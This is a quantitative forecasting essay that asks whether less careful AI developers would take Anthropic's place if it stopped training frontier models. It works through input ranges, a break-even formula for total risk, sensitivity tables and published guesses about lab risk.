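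Anthropic employees who accept "someone worse would do it" as a reason to continue should also check that reasoning by asking whether they would accept it from OpenAI or xAI. Suppose Anthropic's staff think OpenAI is 1.5 times as risky per unit of activity, and OpenAI's staff think the same of Anthropic. The two ratios should be inverses with a product of 1, but their product is 2.25, so at least one group is wrong. Both companies could still have a k above 1 if much of their business would go to a third developer that is worse than either, but both would then be relying on a comparison with that developer.

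### What the record of AI forecasters implies

Even forecasters with no stake in the answer have done badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anything company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

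In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters were closer on revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year, annualised, by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

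The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.93², or 0.86.

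Some predictions were too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that failed, including one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So people underestimated AI's capabilities more than its economic effects, and the claim that less careful developers would replace a safety-focused lab depends on both.

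Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong estimate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities from the computing power this would require and how fast available computing power was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of her premises held up, but that her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Estimating the replacement claim also involves multiplying several plausible numbers, and modest errors in the same direction can compound into a large one.

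In Todd's results, superforecasters, experts and the public all erred in the same direction, so averaging the views of different groups protects against error less than it seems to. Forecast ranges should therefore be wider than the disagreement among forecasters suggests. The results do not show whether P(filled) should be higher or lower, because faster progress helps rivals catch up but also moves the leader further ahead in the same number of months.

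It is hard to say how much wider the range should be. Todd gave ranges for five forecasts. Three outcomes have stayed inside their ranges, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly about a quarter of the time, so the result is only mild evidence of overconfidence. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, also collected readers' 90% ranges for 30 questions about AI and judged them probably too narrow, although it was too early to grade them. In the Freeciv simulations, about half of the results for civilisations' treasuries at the longest horizons were below levels that the AI forecasters had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

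A cautious forecaster could assume that their 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the intervals then need to be about 1.5 times as wide. The earlier estimate of k had a median of 1.5 and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 2.8. Widening that interval by this factor on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.6 to 3.9. The chance that k is at least 1.25 falls from 65% to 60%, and the chance that the successors are safer than Anthropic rises from 20% to 29%. But the mean of k rises from 1.7 to 2.0, because the wider interval makes a very dangerous successor more likely.

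## A worked estimate and its uncertainty

This section combines the separate estimates to answer the forecasting question: if Anthropic stops training frontier models on 1 January 2027 but keeps selling its old ones, will less careful developers have taken its place 24 months later? The numbers are illustrative. Each has some evidence behind it, but another forecaster could read the same evidence and choose different numbers.

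### The inputs

The range for each input comes from evidence already reported. After the lab exits, the risk from rivals' existing work changes by a proportion b, so b = −25% means this work becomes a quarter less dangerous.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Evidence behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(filled) | 45% | 60% | 75% | Past withdrawals, adjusted for the 80% threshold |
| P(successors worse, given filled) | 45% | 65% | 80% | Safety scorecards, release decisions and outside reviews |
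| Replacement share r | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Diversion ratios, supply models and the Chinese search market |
| Risk ratio k | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | The same evidence as for "successors worse" |
| Change in rivals' risk b | −25% | 0 | +30% | Race models, and the loss of Anthropic as an example |

A middle value of 60% for P(filled) seems fair. It is a little below the base rate of 65% because the question requires rivals to win 80% of the lost business, not just most of it. Anthropic's old models would also keep some customers. If they kept 10% of the use that Anthropic would otherwise have served, rivals would need 89% of the rest. The reduction is small because rivals would have two years to build data centres.

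P(successors worse, given filled) stays at 65%, because the reduction for overconfidence and the increase for fiercer competition roughly cancel out.

The table has no row for the catch-up lag because two years is longer than any recent lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's capabilities index for roughly a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that models have held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

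### The probability and the expected share

With the middle values, the probability that less careful developers replace Anthropic is

0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39

In this estimate, the claim has a 40% chance of failing because nobody fills the gap, and a 21% chance of failing because the developers who fill it are not sufficiently worse. Using the low values for both probabilities gives 20%, and using the high values gives 60%. Varying either probability over its range changes the result by about 20 percentage points, so neither is clearly more important.

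For the expected replacement share, a forecaster needs weights for the three values of r. The low and high values are meant as the ends of an 80% interval. A common shortcut gives each end a weight of 30% and the middle value 40%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.76

The average is below the middle value because r can fall far below 0.85 but can't rise far above it. So the expected share is just under the 80% threshold, even though rivals pass it more often than not.

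### Why more steps can make a forecast worse

The claim could be split into more than two steps. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and points out that all eight are much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be about 17%.

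Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead a forecaster who treats them as independent. Suppose replacement requires that customers look for another supplier, that a rival has a good enough model, can raise money, can get chips and has software that suits the customers, that no government intervenes, and that the rival is less careful. Giving each of these seven steps an 80% chance yields an estimate of 21%. But success at one step can make others more likely. A rival that has won Anthropic's customers can raise money, and a rival with money can rent the chips that Anthropic no longer needs. If the first step has an 80% chance, each of the next five has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and the last has a 65% chance, the estimate is 40%.

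A long chain of steps also leaves out other ways the event could happen. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each had an independent 60% chance of expanding enough to fill the gap, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 100%, and a little unwarranted doubt at each of seven steps makes the final estimate much too low. One check is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly, compare it with the result of the chain, and find which step explains any difference.

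### The break-even condition

A company deciding whether to stop needs to know whether its exit would raise or lower total risk, which the yes-or-no question does not quite settle. Let h be the risk from the activity the lab would give up and H the risk from the rest of the industry. Total risk before the exit is h + H. Afterwards it is r × k × h from the activity that successors take up, plus (1 + b) × H from everything they were doing already. The exit therefore lowers total risk if

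r × k × h + b × H < h

Suppose h is 1, H is 3, r is 0.75 and k is 1.5. The lab's exit removes a risk of 1, but its successors add 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. If rivals otherwise carry on as before, total risk rises by 0.125. A fall of 0.125 ÷ 3, or about 4%, in rivals' existing risk would cancel this out, and any larger fall would mean that the exit reduced total risk. If the risk from the activity they took over also fell by the same percentage, about 3% would be enough.

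The simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts a much larger fall than that when the number of teams goes from three to two, but not when it goes from nine to eight.

If b is zero, the condition is r × k < 1. The thresholds in the forecasting question, 0.8 and 1.25, multiply to exactly 1, so a "yes" means that the exit did not lower total risk, unless rivals became more careful. Total risk can still rise if the question resolves "no", as it would if rivals took up only half of the activity but were three times as dangerous with it.

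The condition assumes that risks add. This is nearly true when they are small, but it overstates the lab's effect on the total when they are large. If the lab had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest of the industry independently had a 60% chance, the total would be 68%, not 80%. Removing the lab would lower the total by only eight points. Adding also ignores connections between the risks. For example, a minor accident at one lab might frighten governments into restraining all the others.

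### Running through the combinations

The middle values give a single answer that doesn't reflect how uncertain each input is. A simulation draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is.

With three values each for r, k and b, there are 27 combinations, so a forecaster can list and weight them all instead of drawing at random. If h is 1, H is 3 and the inputs vary independently, the exit has a 40% chance of lowering total risk and a 60% chance of raising it. On average it adds 0.32, which is about a third of the lab's own risk and 8% of the industry total. The 80% interval runs from −1.0, the result if nothing replaced the lab, to +1.4.

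The 60% is higher than the 39% chance that the replacement claim is true, for two reasons. Very careless successors can raise total risk while filling only part of the gap, and rivals can become more reckless in their existing work.

The inputs probably don't vary independently. Anything that makes rivals less careful, such as a fierce race, should raise both b and k. If the two moved in lockstep, the average effect would still be +0.32, but the top of the 80% interval would rise from 1.4 to 2.3. A correlation between r and k would also change the average, because the formula multiplies them. If those two moved in lockstep instead, the average would rise to +0.46. Simulation software often treats inputs as independent unless the user specifies otherwise, so its ranges can easily be too narrow.

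Widening the ranges for k and b by the same factor of 1.5 as before, to allow for overconfidence, leaves the chance that the exit lowers risk at 40%. The average effect nearly doubles, to +0.60, because the worst outcomes become much worse.

### Which input moves the answer most

The table shows how the results change when one input takes its low or high value. For the effect on total risk, the other inputs stay at their middle values. This effect is +0.28 when every input is at its middle value. For the chance that the exit lowers total risk, the other inputs vary as in the full set of combinations.

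| Input | Effect at low value | Effect at high value | Chance of lower risk at low value | Chance of lower risk at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | −0.33 | +0.43 | 58% | 33% |
| k | −0.32 | +1.38 | 70% | 9% |
| b | −0.48 | +1.18 | 79% | 0% |

The risk ratio k has slightly more influence than b on the size of the effect, but b has more influence on its direction. The replacement share r matters least, although arguments about whether "someone else would do it" are mostly about r. b also matters more when the rest of the industry is larger. If H were 6 instead of 3, the same change in rivals' caution would have twice the effect.

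### What published guesses imply

Few people have published numbers for any of this. Those numbers are opinions, mostly from online discussions, but each implies something about the inputs.

One commenter guessed that if an average AI company's influence on the future is −100 per dollar it spends, Anthropic's is −75. Treated as a measure of risk, this gives a k of 100 ÷ 75, or 1.33, which is exactly the break-even point if r is 0.75 and rivals' caution doesn't change. But the −75 also includes the harm the commenter thinks Anthropic does by increasing competition, which belongs in b. The same commenter thought most companies care about 10% as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic 15%. That gives a k of only 1.06 (90 ÷ 85) if risk is proportional to the shortfall, or 1.5 (15 ÷ 10) if risk is inversely proportional to care. The commenter also saw a substantial chance, though below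 50%, that Anthropic is the worst company, because its reputation for safety might prevent good regulation.

Another commenter thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. That implies an r close to zero for frontier research over 24 months. It also implies that the remaining developers depend heavily on the leaders, since Chinese models have a measured lag of about seven months while they have leaders to follow. The guess is weak evidence about what would happen if only one lab stopped, because developers could still follow the other two.

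A third put the chance that Anthropic directly causes an existential catastrophe at 2 to 5%. If h is 3%, the average effect of +0.32 is about one percentage point.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover under five scenarios. The estimates range from 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The highest is about 11 times the lowest, but the scenarios differ mostly in political will and time, which no company controls alone. This suggests that a k of 10 would be very high for a typical successor, and that an exit could matter most by changing what governments do.

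In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the direction of the effect but not its size. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic's absence would increase risk, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He was about to join the company, and his comparison is closer to imagining that Anthropic never existed than that it stops in 2027. He also warned that anyone trying the thought experiment should imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is a question about r and k. He did not think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, but thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public alignment research.

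*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company whose rivals would overtake it within one to 12 months. One option is for the company to stop scaling, let itself be overtaken, put everything into safety research and pass the results to the new leader. If the new leader used the research, both k and b would fall. According to the plan, competitors might plausibly fail to use the research successfully, though that argument could be self-serving.

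The widest disagreement is about b. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that a three-month pause would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. A commenter replied that the chance of this leading to a global pause was very low. Under the break-even condition, if rivals cut their risk by 20% when they follow and change nothing otherwise, a 21% chance that they follow is enough to offset the 0.125 in the earlier example, but a 5% chance is far too low.

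Employees of the leading labs tend towards the pessimistic view. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote in July that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But that is mainly a claim about what a lab would lose, and a lab could lose its whole business by stopping and still lower total risk. No lab paused after tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, according to Lawfare. This suggests that b is close to zero for an appeal, but the people who signed that letter were not giving up a leading AI company.

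### Combining several people's estimates

Suppose three forecasters put the probability that less careful developers replace Anthropic at 5%, 40% and 60%. The plain average is 35%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 27%, because it treats 5% as a much stronger opinion than 40%. That makes sense if the first forecaster knows something the others don't. If the first forecaster is more likely to be overconfident, the median of 40% is safer.

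For k, the geometric mean is better than the plain average. Suppose Anthropic's staff think OpenAI is 1.5 times as risky as Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff think OpenAI is two thirds as risky. The two groups disagree symmetrically, so the average should be 1. The geometric mean is 1, but the plain average is 1.08, which favours Anthropic only because Anthropic is in the denominator.

Forecasters should also compare their inputs before they combine their answers. One might give P(filled) as 90% and P(successors worse, given filled) as 30%, while another gives 30% and 90%. Both get 27%, although they disagree widely about both inputs. Averaging their answers gives 27%, but averaging their inputs gives 60% for each and a product of 36%. No formula can settle which estimate is better. The forecasters need to find out why they differ, and each may have good evidence for only one of the inputs.

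### One number or a range

A bet or a forecasting question requires a single number, and these inputs give 39%. A range is more useful for a decision when its values point to different choices. Here the effect on total risk runs from −1.0 to +1.4, so reporting only the average of +0.32 would make the case against stopping look much stronger than it is.

The 20 to 60% range around the 39% shows how far the probability moves when a forecaster chooses other defensible inputs. Nobody has calculated a chance that the "true" probability lies inside this range, so it means something different from the 80% interval for total risk.

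### The observation worth most

New evidence is valuable if it could change a decision. Somebody who accepted these inputs and wanted only to minimise total risk would not stop today, because stopping adds 0.32 on average. If they learned that b was −25%, they would stop, because stopping would then remove 0.47 on average. There is a 30% chance of learning this, so finding out the value of b would reduce expected risk by 0.3 × 0.47, or 0.14 of the lab's own risk. The same calculation gives 0.10 for k and 0.06 for r.

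It would therefore be most valuable to observe how rivals' caution changes when a competitor stops. Outside reviewers based at several companies could record how long each company tests its models and how much computing power it spends on safety, before and after a rival's pause. Suppose they found that the other companies had lengthened their tests, a result with a 60% chance if b is −25%, 30% if b is zero and 10% if b is +30%. The chance that an exit lowers total risk would then rise from 40% to 58%, and the average effect would fall from +0.32 to −0.05.

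A long pause with no announced end would be more likely than Anthropic's current delay to provide evidence that strong, but it would also harm the lab more.
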